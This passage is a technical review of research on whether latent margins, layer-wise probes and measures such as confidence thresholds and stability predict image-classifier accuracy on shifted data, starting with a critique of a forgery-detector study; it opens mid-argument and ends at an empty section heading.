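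A correlation of about 0.04 would be statistically distinguishable from zero with 2,760 independent pairs, but with 138 it would have to be about 0.17. The effective sample size is closer to 138, or lower, because many of the detectors share most of their settings. The 20 targets are also similar to one another, so they are much weaker evidence than 20 unrelated shifts would be. They show that the result doesn't depend on one exact setting for sharpening or denoising, but they may provide little more evidence than a single target would.

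Shared settings cause another problem. If one kind of normalisation produces both large margins and small gaps, the two will be correlated across the whole set even if margins don't predict the gaps among detectors with the same normalisation. The 2020 competition made comparisons within groups that shared settings, but Simon de Kergunic and colleagues don't.

The experiment used a single seed. It shows that margins and gaps vary together when the design and training settings change, but it doesn't show that margins explain why the three detectors described earlier, which had the same settings and source accuracy, scored 66%, 72% and 74%. Measuring the margins of, say, 50 detectors that differ only in their seed would have tested this directly.

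The earlier result of Jiang and colleagues can't make up for these weaknesses, because it concerns matched data.

### A small gap can mean a weak detector

The researchers also compared the settings with each other, using M₂ calculated from only the first and last layers because this strengthened the correlation with the gap. The table below gives their medians and the largest gap for each setting. The last column, which is not in their table, roughly estimates target accuracy by subtracting the median gap from the median source accuracy.

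| Setting | Source accuracy | M₂ | Median gap | Largest gap | Rough target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance normalisation | 80% | 0.83 | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Batch normalisation | 82% | 0.66 | 10% | 21% | 72% |
| Layer normalisation | 82% | 0.82 | 6% | 11% | 76% |
| Local response normalisation | 83% | 0.63 | 6% | 16% | 77% |
| Group normalisation | 85% | 0.81 | 7% | 15% | 78% |
| Average pooling | 82% | 0.83 | 7% | 15% | 75% |
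| Max pooling | 83% | 0.69 | 6% | 21% | 77% |
| Dropout 0.2 | 82% | 0.77 | 6% | 15% | 76% |
| Dropout 0.3 | 83% | 0.76 | 6% | 16% | 77% |
| Dropout 0.4 | 82% | 0.77 | 6% | 16% | 76% |
| Dropout 0.5 | 83% | 0.76 | 7% | 20% | 76% |
| Dropout 0.6 | 83% | 0.79 | 8% | 21% | 75% |
| Batch size 16 | 84% | 0.79 | 7% | 20% | 77% |
| Batch size 32 | 83% | 0.78 | 7% | 18% | 76% |
| Batch size 64 | 80% | 0.76 | 6% | 21% | 74% |
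| Batch size 128 | 77% | 0.69 | 5% | 11% | 72% |

The last column is only approximate, because the difference between two medians is not always the median of the differences. For example, if three detectors have source accuracies of 76%, 82% and 88% and gaps of 2, 12 and 6 points, subtracting the medians gives 82 − 6 = 76%, but their target accuracies are 74%, 70% and 82%, with a median of 74%. The published figures are also rounded, so differences of a point or two in this column mean little.

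Even so, the batch sizes show why the gap is misleading by itself. Detectors trained with a batch size of 128 have the smallest median gap, 5 points, but also the lowest source accuracy, so they are right on only about 72% of target patches. Those trained with a batch size of 16 have a gap of 7 points but are right on about 77%, which makes 16 the better choice. Both groups lose about a fifth of their advantage over guessing (5 of 27 points for a batch size of 128, and 7 of 34 for 16).

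Something similar applies to the advice against long training. Reducing the batch size from 128 to 16 raises source accuracy by 7 points and the gap by 2, so target accuracy rises too. Higher source accuracy would lower target accuracy only if the gap grew by more than source accuracy did.

Simon de Kergunic and colleagues recommend instance normalisation and average pooling, and attribute their robustness to large margins. Of the five kinds of normalisation, instance normalisation has the largest median margin score and the smallest gap. It loses only about a tenth of its advantage over guessing, while batch normalisation loses nearly a third, so its small gap isn't merely the result of a weak detector. But the rough target accuracies of instance, group, layer and local response normalisation are within two points of each other, and only batch normalisation clearly differs from the rest.

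The case for average pooling is weaker. Its median margin score is much higher than max pooling's (0.83 against 0.69), but its median gap is also slightly larger. It does better in the worst case, losing 15 points compared with 21 for max pooling.

The medians mostly fit the hypothesis only in the normalisation rows. An exception there is local response normalisation, which has the smallest margin score but a gap no larger than that of layer normalisation. For batch size, settings with larger margins have larger gaps, and the researchers concede that margins don't really explain its effect. They also find that dropout makes no significant difference, and the dropout setting with the largest median margin also has the largest median gap. Much of the correlation in the quantile plots could therefore come from differences between kinds of normalisation.

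Those differences might have little to do with margins. Instance normalisation rescales each filter's output separately for each image. If denoising made all the noise in a patch half as strong, instance normalisation would cancel the change, and the representation would barely move. Batch normalisation normally uses averages stored during training, so it would pass the weaker noise on to layers that weren't trained on it. Real denoising is less uniform, but the example shows how a detector could be robust because processing moves its representations less, whatever its margins are. The researchers could have checked this by measuring how far the processing moved each detector's representations.

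### The advice to pick the largest margin

Simon de Kergunic and colleagues recommend that analysts train a detector several times with different settings and choose the version with the largest margins in the first and last layers. The main advantage of this method is that it needs no target images, meaning images like those the analyst will examine. Other methods in image forensics either need such images or require the analyst to guess how they were processed and apply the same processing to the training images.

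They did not test the advice on new detectors. They used the gaps of the 138 detectors to find which layers and which power worked best, so the same detectors can't show how well the chosen score works in general. A fair test would fix the score first, then train new detectors, pick the one with the highest score, and compare its target accuracy with that of the others. They also don't report the target accuracy of the existing detector with the largest margins.

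It's also unclear whether the advice beats choosing the detector with the highest source accuracy. For normalisation, choosing by margin score selects instance normalisation, with a target accuracy of about 77%, while choosing by source accuracy selects group normalisation, with about 78%. For pooling, the margin score leads to about 75% and source accuracy to about 77%. For batch size, both lead to 16. These comparisons use medians for groups of detectors, so they don't show which rule would pick the better individual detector, but they give no sign that margins would do better.

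Margins might still be worth measuring in two situations. The first is when several detectors have the same source accuracy, as the three with different seeds did, so source accuracy can't help to choose between them. The second is when an analyst cares more about the worst case than the typical one. The largest gap was 6 points with instance normalisation and 15 with group normalisation, a difference that more than makes up for instance normalisation's lower source accuracy.

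### No test on other detectors yet

In 2024, the researchers planned to repeat the experiment on Noiseprint, which extracts the noise pattern characteristic of a camera model, and on TruFor, a more recent forgery detector. If the correlation persisted, they wanted to train detectors to maximise latent margins.

No published replication seems to exist for either detector or any other. The French version from 2025 uses the same 2,760 pairs but omits the comparison of settings. It shows plots for the first and last layers and reports no correlation for the other layers. It again leaves other detectors to future research.

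Itier, one of the researchers, coordinates a project on the same general problem. The project began in September 2023 and is due to run for four years. Its summary, *Checking Image Integrity for Anticipating Influence Attacks*, published by the French national research agency (ANR), describes new detectors for AI-generated images and a different way to make detectors work on unfamiliar data, by transforming target images so that their features resemble those of the training images. The summary doesn't mention margins.

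## Which layers carry information about shifted data?

In the forgery detectors, only margins in the first and last layers were linked to the source-target gap. The middle layers may still contain useful information about shifted data, because a latent margin depends on how the rest of the network uses a layer's activations as well as on what they contain. In other networks, a new classifier trained on an earlier layer's activations often does better on shifted data than one trained on the last hidden layer's.

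### Margins and probes

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on one layer's activations without changing the network. A linear probe's accuracy shows how well a linear classifier can tell the classes apart at that layer. The network's own remaining layers define the boundary for a latent margin, so measuring it requires no new classifier.

Suppose a layer has two activations, and the training images lie at (2, 0.1) for one class and (−2, −0.1) for the other. The first activation predicts the label in both source and target data, while the second is a shortcut feature. The next layer ignores the first activation and multiplies the second by 10. The boundary is where the second activation is zero, so every image has a margin of 0.1 and a normalised margin of about 0.05. But a maximum-margin linear probe trained on this layer would rely almost entirely on the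 first activation, and would still classify the images correctly if the shortcut reversed.

In the next layer, the images lie at 1 and −1, and their normalised margin is 1, about twenty times larger than in the previous layer. But this layer contains only the shortcut, so a probe trained there on source labels would get every image wrong after the reversal. The previous layer is the better place to train a new classifier, despite its smaller margins.

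### What each operation does

Belcher (2025), in *Towards an Understanding of Generalisation in Deep Learning*, examined margins and probes after every operation in four VGG networks. VGG networks apply convolutions, ReLU steps (which replace negative values with zero) and max pooling in a single sequence, followed by fully connected layers. The networks classified images from CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes. All tests used matched data.

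Belcher used a layer's noise tolerance as a stand-in for its margin. To measure it, Belcher added random noise to the layer's activations, passed them through the rest of the network, and recorded accuracy as the noise scale rose from 0 to 5. Tolerance is the area between the accuracy curve and chance. An 11-layer network with 82.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a maximum tolerance of (0.822 − 0.1) × 5 = 3.61. Wider margins should usually raise tolerance, although tolerance is an average over random directions and a margin is the distance to the decision boundary in the worst direction.

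The effect of an operation depended heavily on the kind of noise.

| | Noise in the 50 directions of greatest variation | Equal noise in all directions |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Raises tolerance | Mixed, with the largest falls |
| ReLU | Lowers tolerance | Mixed |
| Max pooling | Lowers tolerance | Large rises |
| Most tolerant part of the network | Middle | End |

Equal noise in all directions more closely resembles a latent margin, which allows displacement in any direction. Noise in the 50 main directions is more like Mouton's constrained margin, which ignores directions in which images barely vary. The middle layers can therefore look robust or fragile depending on which directions are included, and a real shift may resemble neither kind of noise.

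Belcher then trained linear probes at the same points. Their accuracy rose gradually through the network. By the end, it was about equal to the full network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, and it reached 45–50% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 55–60% for the full networks. Convolutions usually lowered probe accuracy, and the ReLU steps after them raised it by more than it had fallen. A convolution is linear, so it can't make classes linearly separable if they weren't already, but it can rearrange the activations so that the ReLU step makes the classes separable.

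Max pooling barely changed probe accuracy, although it discarded three quarters of the activations. But it greatly increased tolerance to noise in all directions. An operation can therefore widen the apparent margin without making the classes easier for a new classifier to separate.

The VGG networks had no normalisation layers, so these experiments can't explain why the kind of normalisation mattered so much in the forgery detectors. In principle, batch normalisation doesn't limit what a linear probe could achieve, since the probe's weights can undo the fixed rescaling. Instance normalisation, however, erases differences between images that no later classifier can recover. Losing them helps if they come from the shift and hurts if they indicate the class.

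### Classifiers trained on earlier layers

In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained a linear probe on each layer of published networks, mostly ResNets and vision transformers, without changing the networks' weights. They then compared the best probe on an earlier layer with a probe on the last hidden layer, testing both on shifted data that kept the same classes.

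In one setting, they trained the probes on labelled target images. In the other, which they call zero-shot, they trained the probes only on source images. They still used labelled target images to choose the layer and the training settings, so the zero-shot method also needs some target labels.

The table shows the gain from probing the best earlier layer instead of the last hidden layer, with probes trained on source images. For the bird and face datasets, the gain is in worst-group accuracy.

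| Kind of shift | Target | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Digits whose colour no longer predicts the label in the same way | 7 |
| Shortcut | Waterbirds | 7.7 |
| Shortcut | CelebA faces | 26.0 |
| Shortcut | MultiCelebA faces, with several shortcuts | 25.2 |
| Corruption | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2 to 5 |
| Corruption | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 1 to 3 |
| Style | Silhouettes, and images with conflicting shape and texture | 2 |
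| Style | ImageNet renditions | 0.3 |

The gains are largest for shortcuts, where the argument for wide margins is weakest. For renditions, they are almost zero.

A gain may occur because the last hidden layer has lost useful information, or because the layer still contains that information but a probe trained on source images relies on something else. Training the probes on target labels helps to distinguish these explanations. On Waterbirds, probes trained this way reached 93.9% on the last hidden layer and 94.0% on the layer before it. The last hidden layer had evidently lost very little, and the problem was learning from source images which features to use.

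On the coloured digits, the best earlier layer of the ResNets was still 16.8 points ahead with target labels, so some information had probably become inaccessible to a linear classifier. The ResNets' gain was 6.3 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on corrupted CIFAR-100. These figures slightly favour the earlier layers, because Uselis and Oh reported whichever layer had the highest target accuracy. For transformers, the differences on the same three datasets were only +1.1, +1.3 and −0.2 points.

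Earlier layers helped most when target labels were scarce. On MultiCelebA, the advantage was 27 points when the researchers used at most 3% of the available target images, but only 6.3 points when they used all of them. The best layer also varied between datasets. In their layer-by-layer comparison, the second-to-last hidden layer always beat the last one, but on CelebA a layer further back also did well, with 80.6% accuracy on the worst group.

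Uselis and Oh suggest that earlier layers do better because a shift changes their activations less. For each group of images, such as blond men, they calculated a sensitivity score:

sensitivity = |1 − D(training, test) / D(training, training)|

D is the average squared distance between representations. If D is 10 among training images and 13 between training and test images, the score is 0.3. On the face datasets, rare groups had much higher scores in the last hidden layer than in earlier layers.

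However, a high score may reflect a train-test gap within a group rather than sensitivity to a shift. In these datasets, the shift changes how common each group is, but the images within a group are of the same kind in training and testing. The network may have memorised its few training images of blond men and so represent new ones differently. The researchers mention memorisation as a possible cause of the last layer's poor results. They also report similar sensitivity results for corrupted images, where this objection is weaker.

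### The tunnel effect

Later layers can also discard information that the source task doesn't need. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained probes on every layer of several networks and found that the networks divide into two parts. The early layers, called the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The remaining layers, called the tunnel, compress the representations and add little to probe accuracy. The paper places the start of the tunnel at the layer where a probe first reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy.

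| Network | Source data | Start of the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | Layer 4 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | Layer 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | Layer 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | Layer 20 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | Layer 29 |

The measure of compression was the number of directions in which a layer's representations vary by more than a tiny amount. In the tunnel of VGG-19, this number fell to roughly the number of classes. Representations of images from the same class moved closer together, and the centres of different classes moved apart. The tunnel layers still matter, since resetting their weights to their values before training greatly reduced the network's accuracy.

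Masarczyk and colleagues then trained probes to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100 in networks that had learned only CIFAR-10. Probe accuracy fell through the tunnel, and the best layer was usually the last one before it. They call this a loss of out-of-distribution performance, but the probes were trained on labelled images of new classes, so the experiment tests transfer to a new task. It doesn't show that the original network would lose accuracy on blurred or restyled images of its own classes.

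The effect also depends on how a network is trained. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks and 8,604 probes. For each target dataset, they divided the probe accuracy at the last hidden layer by the accuracy at the best layer. If the best layer reaches 60% and the last hidden layer 45%, the network retains 45/60 = 75% of its best accuracy. Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80% on average across eight targets, and four retained at least 95%.

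| Change | Retained before | Retained after |
|---|---|---|
| Add cropped and flipped training images | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Remove max pooling from the first two stages of a VGG network | 64.9% | 84.4% |
| Reduce a VGG network from 17 layers to 11 | 69.4% | 89.2% |

More classes in the source data also weakened the tunnel considerably, while more images per class had little effect. Higher resolution weakened it too. In one 17-layer network, target accuracy began to fall at layer 9 with training images 32 pixels wide, and at layer 13 with images 224 pixels wide. Among eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet, most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had weak ones. Harun and colleagues conclude that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data, and that with enough diversity there is no tunnel.

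This matters for the evidence on margins because Jiang and colleagues used only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and every CIFAR network that Harun and colleagues trained had a tunnel. Relations between margins and accuracy in CIFAR networks may not hold for networks trained on larger and more varied data. The forgery detectors have only two classes, which should strengthen a tunnel, but they also have few layers, which should weaken it.

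Transformers trained on ImageNet show a related pattern. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) found that stronger shifts made probes on the final layers do worse relative to those on earlier layers. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found the same trend, but also that accuracy rose steadily towards the final layers once the whole network had been fine-tuned on the target. It treats lower accuracy after fine-tuning as a sign of greater shift, with accuracies from 99.2% on flowers to 89.6% on images with speckle noise. This measure is rough because a dataset can be hard without differing much from the source.

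The most informative layer also depends on the architecture. In *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024) trained six modern networks on 15 classes and measured how well each layer separated five classes the networks had not learned. The best layer was in the middle for some networks and at the end for others, though for a given network it was usually the same on photographs and on Chinese calligraphy. Networks with high accuracy on the learned classes did not always separate the new ones well.

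### More separation, less transfer

If later layers can separate the source classes while losing other information, training methods that increase separation might make the features less useful elsewhere. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with nine training losses, eight networks for each. They measured class separation in the last hidden layer as

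R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall)

The distances depend only on the angles between representations. If the average distance is 0.3 within classes and 0.5 overall, R² is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. Linear classifiers were then trained on the same layer to recognise the classes of other datasets.

| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Transfer to car models | Transfer to CIFAR-100 |
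|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% | 76.9% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 54.8% | 75.2% |
| Penalty on large logits | 77.7% | 0.60 | 48.3% | 72.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% | 71.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% | 56.3% |

Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93. The losses produced consistent differences only in about the last third of the network. When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on the new datasets, the average accuracies were all between 85.1% and 86.4%.

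Class separation can affect normalised margins, although it isn't itself a margin because its formula doesn't involve a decision boundary. Suppose two equally common classes have centres directly opposite each other, each at a distance of 1 from a flat boundary, and images vary around their class centre with total variance v. The average signed margin is 1 and the total variation is 1 + v, so the normalised average is 1/√(1 + v). If v falls from 3 to 0.21, the normalised average rises from 0.5 to 0.91. A late layer can therefore gain larger normalised margins just by discarding variation within each class, including variation that another task would need.

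Shifted images, such as blurred photographs of cats, still belong to the original classes, while transfer to a task such as identifying car models involves new ones. The transfer results therefore do not show that wide margins reduce accuracy on shifted data. When Kornblith and colleagues tested the networks on shifted images of the original classes, accuracy differed much less between losses than it did in transfer. When they trained a new final layer on ImageNet photographs that the networks had not seen, the networks with greater class separation did better. Discarding variation within a class is harmful if a new task needs that variation, but it may be harmless or even useful if the classes stay the same.

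### Why margins in middle layers might be uninformative

In VGG-19, a linear classifier at layer 7 of 19 reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy on CIFAR-10. The explanation from Simon de Kergunic and colleagues, that middle layers don't need to separate the classes, therefore doesn't hold for networks in general.

A more likely explanation is the one Mouton and colleagues gave for the weakness of input margins, that the nearest boundary point may lie in a direction in which images don't realistically move. The same may be true in a middle layer with many activations. After strong compression, the activations in a late layer of a two-class network may vary mainly along one direction, between the classes. If shifted images also stay close to that direction, nearly every displacement is towards the boundary or away from it, so the size of the margin matters more.

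This explanation is speculative, because shifted images might leave the few directions that source images occupy. It also doesn't explain why first-layer margins were informative, though that layer's unusual noise filters might. Middle-layer margins can also be informative, since they helped predict the train-test gap in Jiang and colleagues' matched-data experiments.

Compression could also make margins in late layers less useful. If both classes in the example above shrink to single points, v is zero and the normalised average is always 1, so it can't distinguish one network from another. Probes trained on each layer of the forgery detectors and tested on processed images would show whether the middle layers lack useful information or margins fail to measure it.

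### Separation along weight-activation paths

*A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026) proposes measuring separation between classes by the connections that contribute most to a layer's output. In a fully connected layer, activation aⱼ contributes wᵢⱼaⱼ to neuron i, where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection. Khaitan and Banerjee call a connection significant for an image if the size of its contribution exceeds a threshold based on the sum of all contributions to that neuron. They record how often each connection is significant for each class, and measure the separation between two classes by how much these frequencies differ.

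The measure fell sharply on renditions of ImageNet classes.

| Network | Separation on ImageNet | Separation on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.365 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.227 | 0.078 |
| ViT-B/32, a transformer | 0.121 | 0.034 |

The renditions cover only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so some of the drop may come from the different mix of classes. A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 showed a milder form of this pattern. Its separation was 0.28 on CIFAR-10, 0.19 on a newer test set collected to resemble CIFAR-10, and 0.12 on matching classes from Tiny ImageNet.

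If the contributions to a neuron add up to a negative number, the threshold is negative too, so every connection to that neuron counts as significant, however small its contribution. The neurons in the last layer produce the logits, so the measure there partly reflects which logits are negative.

Khaitan and Banerjee also measured separation from plain activations and found no consistent pattern. One measure was the average distance between the activations of images from different classes. Training on correct labels raised it from 13.6 to 15.7 in InceptionV3 but lowered it from 21.1 to 13.7 in ResNet-50. In an InceptionV3 that had memorised random labels, the distance was higher still, at 29.6.

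Part of this inconsistency comes from scale, because larger activations are farther apart even if the classes overlap just as much. To correct for this, we can divide the distance between classes by the average distance within them. Training increased this relative separation from 1.02 to 1.03 in ResNet-50 and from 1.10 to 1.34 in the transformer, but still reduced it slightly in InceptionV3. This comparison isn't direct evidence against normalised latent margins, which correct for a layer's scale and measure distance to a boundary rather than between classes.

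The framework also doesn't test the hypothesis about margins. It compares the same network across datasets or training conditions, rather than testing whether networks with greater separation have higher target accuracy. InceptionV3 has the greatest separation on ImageNet and ResNet-50 has the greatest on the renditions, so the ranking of networks by separation depends on the dataset. Computing the separation on target data requires target labels.

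## How do margins compare with other predictors of accuracy on shifted data?

Many quantities besides latent margins might predict accuracy after a shift, and a fair comparison must account for the data each one requires.

| Data needed | Predictors |
|---|---|
| Source data only | Source accuracy, latent margins on training images, sharpness |
| Unlabelled target images, usually with source data | Confidence thresholds, stability under small alterations, separation of features |
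| Labelled target images | Accuracy itself |

A few labelled target images make prediction much less necessary. With 100 of them, the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is about 4.6 points. Margins are therefore most useful to someone who has no target images.

Someone with only source data can usually still measure source accuracy, so a margin score is worth computing only if it improves on what source accuracy alone predicts. Like any score computed only from source data, it ranks the networks in the same order for every target. If one network is better under blur and another on sketches, the score must rank them incorrectly for one of the two targets.

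### Source accuracy as the baseline

Source accuracy is often hard to beat as a predictor of target accuracy. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested 13 networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and found a Spearman rank correlation of 0.99 between accuracy on clean and corrupted images. Spearman correlations are usually larger than the Kendall correlations Mouton used. Many studies have found a nearly linear relation between source and target accuracy, a pattern known as accuracy on the line.

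A network's effective robustness is its distance above or below that line. If the line predicts a target accuracy of 70% for networks with a source accuracy of 84%, a network that reaches a target accuracy of 74% has an effective robustness of 4 points. A margin score would have to predict this difference.

The 13 networks were fairly easy to rank because their source accuracies differed a lot. Seven of them ranged from 84% to 95%. Source accuracy is less useful when networks have similar source accuracies, and useless when they are tied, as the three forgery detectors with different seeds were.

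Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, found the same problem in a much larger experiment. They trained about 12,000 networks on three collections: RotatedMNIST (digits turned by different angles), PACS (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and VLCS (five classes of object from four sets of photographs). They trained each network on some parts of a collection and tested it on a part left out. The average rank correlation between source error and target error was 0.71, but networks with the same source accuracy often had quite different target accuracies.

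### Forty measures on 12,000 networks

Vedantam and colleagues then looked for measures that would explain these differences. They computed the measures on half of each target's images and the target error on the other half. Their supplement lists the results for about 40 measures. They reversed the sign of a measure where necessary to make its correlation positive, so a high correlation doesn't always mean that the measure worked in the expected direction. For example, networks with larger path norms had lower target error, the opposite of what was expected.

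They also tested whether each measure added anything to source error, by fitting

predicted target error = α × source error + β × measure

They fitted this once for all the data, then separately for each environment (a collection with a particular choice of training parts). The table gives rank correlations with target error.

| Measure | Needs target images | Alone | With source error, one fit | With source error, separate fits |
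|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | No | 0.71 | – | – |
| Entropy on source images | No | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Path norm | No | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Sharpness | No | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Entropy on target images | Yes | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Jacobian norm | Yes | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Distance between source and target features | Yes | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes. With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. Sharpness measures how much a small change to the weights worsens a network's performance on its training data. Zou and colleagues had linked sharpness to error on shifted data in theory, but in this comparison sharpness alone was almost useless for predicting accuracy.

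None of the three source-only measures improved on source error, even with separate fits. All three measures that used target images did, although the separate fits need target labels, which someone facing a new target doesn't have. The source-only result is discouraging for margins, because low entropy on source images, much like a large output margin, means large differences between logits. Vedantam and colleagues found that source entropy was mostly redundant with source error, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two on RotatedMNIST.

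But the experiment doesn't settle the question, because none of the 40 measures was a margin in input or latent space. Two networks with equally confident outputs can have different latent margins.

Entropy on target images did slightly better than source error overall, but only because of RotatedMNIST, where its correlation was 0.85 against 0.74. Source error was the better predictor on VLCS and PACS. Vedantam and colleagues suggest an explanation for the RotatedMNIST result. For networks trained on rotations of 30 to 75 degrees, source error is the same whether the target is digits at 0 degrees or at 15, but entropy is lower at 15 degrees, where the networks are also more accurate. Part of entropy's advantage may come from showing which target is easier, which doesn't help anyone choose a network for one particular target.

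### The Jacobian and the margin's denominator

Of these measures, the Jacobian norm is the most similar to a margin. The Jacobian J is a table of how fast each output changes as each pixel changes, and each row is the gradient of one output. The norm of J is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

If the outputs are logits, two of these rows are the gradients that appear in the linear formula for the input margin, (f₁ − f₂) / ‖∇f₁ − ∇f₂‖. The denominator can't be larger than √2 times the Jacobian norm, which gives

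approximate input margin ≥ (f₁ − f₂) / (√2 ‖J‖)

For example, the gradients (2, 1) and (−1, −3) differ by (3, 4), which has length 5. The Jacobian norm is √15, or 3.87, and √2 times that is 5.48. If the logits differ by 5, the margin is 5/5 = 1 and the bound is 5/5.48 = 0.91.

A small Jacobian norm therefore implies a large margin only if the logit difference isn't also small. Unlike the margin, the norm depends on the scale of the logits. Vedantam and colleagues also computed the norm at the input on target images, whereas the margins in the forgery study were computed in hidden layers on source images.

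The Jacobian norm's correlation with target error averaged 0.42, but it was 0.83 on RotatedMNIST and about zero on both PACS and VLCS. A good result on one kind of shift may therefore not carry over to another. Margins might still predict accuracy on photographs, since their numerator could supply information that the Jacobian norm lacks.

### Confidence thresholds

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates a network's accuracy on unlabelled target images. It first sets a confidence threshold using labelled source images that the network has not trained on. If the network classifies 84% of these images correctly, the threshold is the confidence level that 84% of them exceed. The predicted target accuracy is the share of target images that exceed the same threshold.

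In a two-class network, counting the images above a confidence threshold is equivalent to counting those above a margin threshold. The confidence is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference between the two logits, so a confidence above 0.9 means a logit difference above 2.2. At the last hidden layer, the latent margin is d divided by a number that is the same for every image. Replacing confidence with this margin would therefore give exactly the same prediction, because the images stay in the same order and the threshold changes to match.

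For a forgery detector, then, ATC is already based on last-layer margins. Unlike the margin score, which uses only source images, ATC compares the margins on source images with those on target images. No such equivalence holds at earlier layers, where the gradient varies from image to image.

ATC was the most accurate of three methods that Kalita and Singh used to estimate accuracy on corrupted images. It was wrong by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 9.1 for a network's average confidence.

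### Stability under small alterations

Another predictor measures how stable a network's answers are when the target images are altered slightly. In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) made ten altered copies of each image and calculated the share of the network's 11 answers, including its answer for the original, that matched the most common one. If nine answers agree, the image's stability is 9/11, or 0.82. The network's score is its average stability over the target images. The method needs no labels because it doesn't check whether the most common answer is right.

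An earlier version of *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance* (Ng, Hulkund and colleagues, 2023) reported an R² of 0.89 for predicting the target accuracy of image classifiers, compared with 0.63 for ATC. The 2023 version separated the small photographs from the digits and added shifts from ImageNet. The ranges for ATC cover two ways of measuring confidence.

| Targets | R², stability | R², ATC |
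|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and similar sets | 0.90 | 0.64–0.66 |
| Digits | 0.76 | 0.62–0.69 |
| Shifts from ImageNet | 0.71 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Photographs chosen because a network misclassified them | 0.58 | 0.16–0.21 |

The advantage is much smaller on the ordinary ImageNet shifts than on CIFAR-10. On those ImageNet shifts, both methods had an average prediction error of about 12 points. Ng and colleagues predict accuracy from stability with a straight line fitted to other networks whose accuracy on the same target is known. Someone without target labels could therefore use stability to rank networks, but not to predict accuracy this way. Ng and colleagues also don't report how well source accuracy would have predicted target accuracy.

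The alterations used to compute a stability score have to preserve the label. On digits, a score based on flips and crops had a Kendall correlation of −0.32 with accuracy, because a flipped or badly cropped digit may no longer be recognisable. A score based on a mixture of many kinds of alteration had a correlation of 0.64.

Stability also becomes less informative as the target moves away from the source. Ng and colleagues trained 200 small networks to tell whether points were inside or outside a 16-dimensional sphere, using training points from around one pole. Stability ranked the networks well on nearby points, but the correlation fell to about zero by 45 degrees from the pole and was negative on the far side. ATC behaved almost identically. A network can be perfectly stable and still inaccurate if it gives the same answer everywhere.

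### When stability adds to confidence

Stability and margins are closely related. Kalita and Singh proved that an alteration can change a network's answer only if

logit difference ≤ √2 × length of the change in the logits

Suppose an alteration changes the two logits from 3 and 1 to 1.9 and 2.1. The change is (−1.1, 1.1), which has length 1.56, and √2 times that is 2.2. This exceeds the original difference of 2, as the rule requires. The rule is the displacement argument applied to the logits themselves. Stability therefore depends on both the margin and the displacement, but a source margin does not include the displacement. However, the researcher chooses the alterations that produce the displacement, and these may not resemble the shift.

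Kalita and Singh tested whether stability helps identify individual wrong answers. They applied six mild alterations, such as a 2-degree rotation and light compression, and combined the stability of the answer and of its confidence into one score. They measured how often a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. On clean images, the combined score reached 0.82 for convolutional networks, while plain confidence reached 0.88 and needed only one pass through the network instead of seven.

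The alterations moved correctly and incorrectly classified images by about the same amount. Among images with similar logit differences, how far an image moved identified errors with a score of only 0.515. Whether an answer changed depended mostly on the logit difference, which was already known.

Stability helped on images with added noise, where networks were far too confident. It beat the logit difference by 0.05 to 0.11 on four kinds of noise, but did worse on blurred images. Of the alterations used to test stability, blurring was the most useful, probably because it removes some of the noise that caused the error. To combine stability with confidence, Kalita and Singh had to fit a model to labelled images. Adding stability improved the score on noisy images by 0.13 when the model was fitted to images with the same corruption, by 0.07 when it was fitted to images with other kinds of noise,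 and by only 0.002 when it was fitted only to images with other families of corruption.

These results are compatible with those of Ng and colleagues, who ranked whole networks by their stability on target images. When Kalita and Singh compared whole networks, they measured stability on clean images, and adding it to clean accuracy barely improved their predictions of accuracy after corruption.

Their analysis of effective robustness is a useful warning for research on margins. Across the 13 networks, effective robustness had a correlation of 0.79 with clean stability, but this fell to 0.19 when they removed one network with a badly trained final layer and refitted the line on a different scale. The forgery study reports neither effective robustness nor a check of this kind.

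### Scores from logits and features

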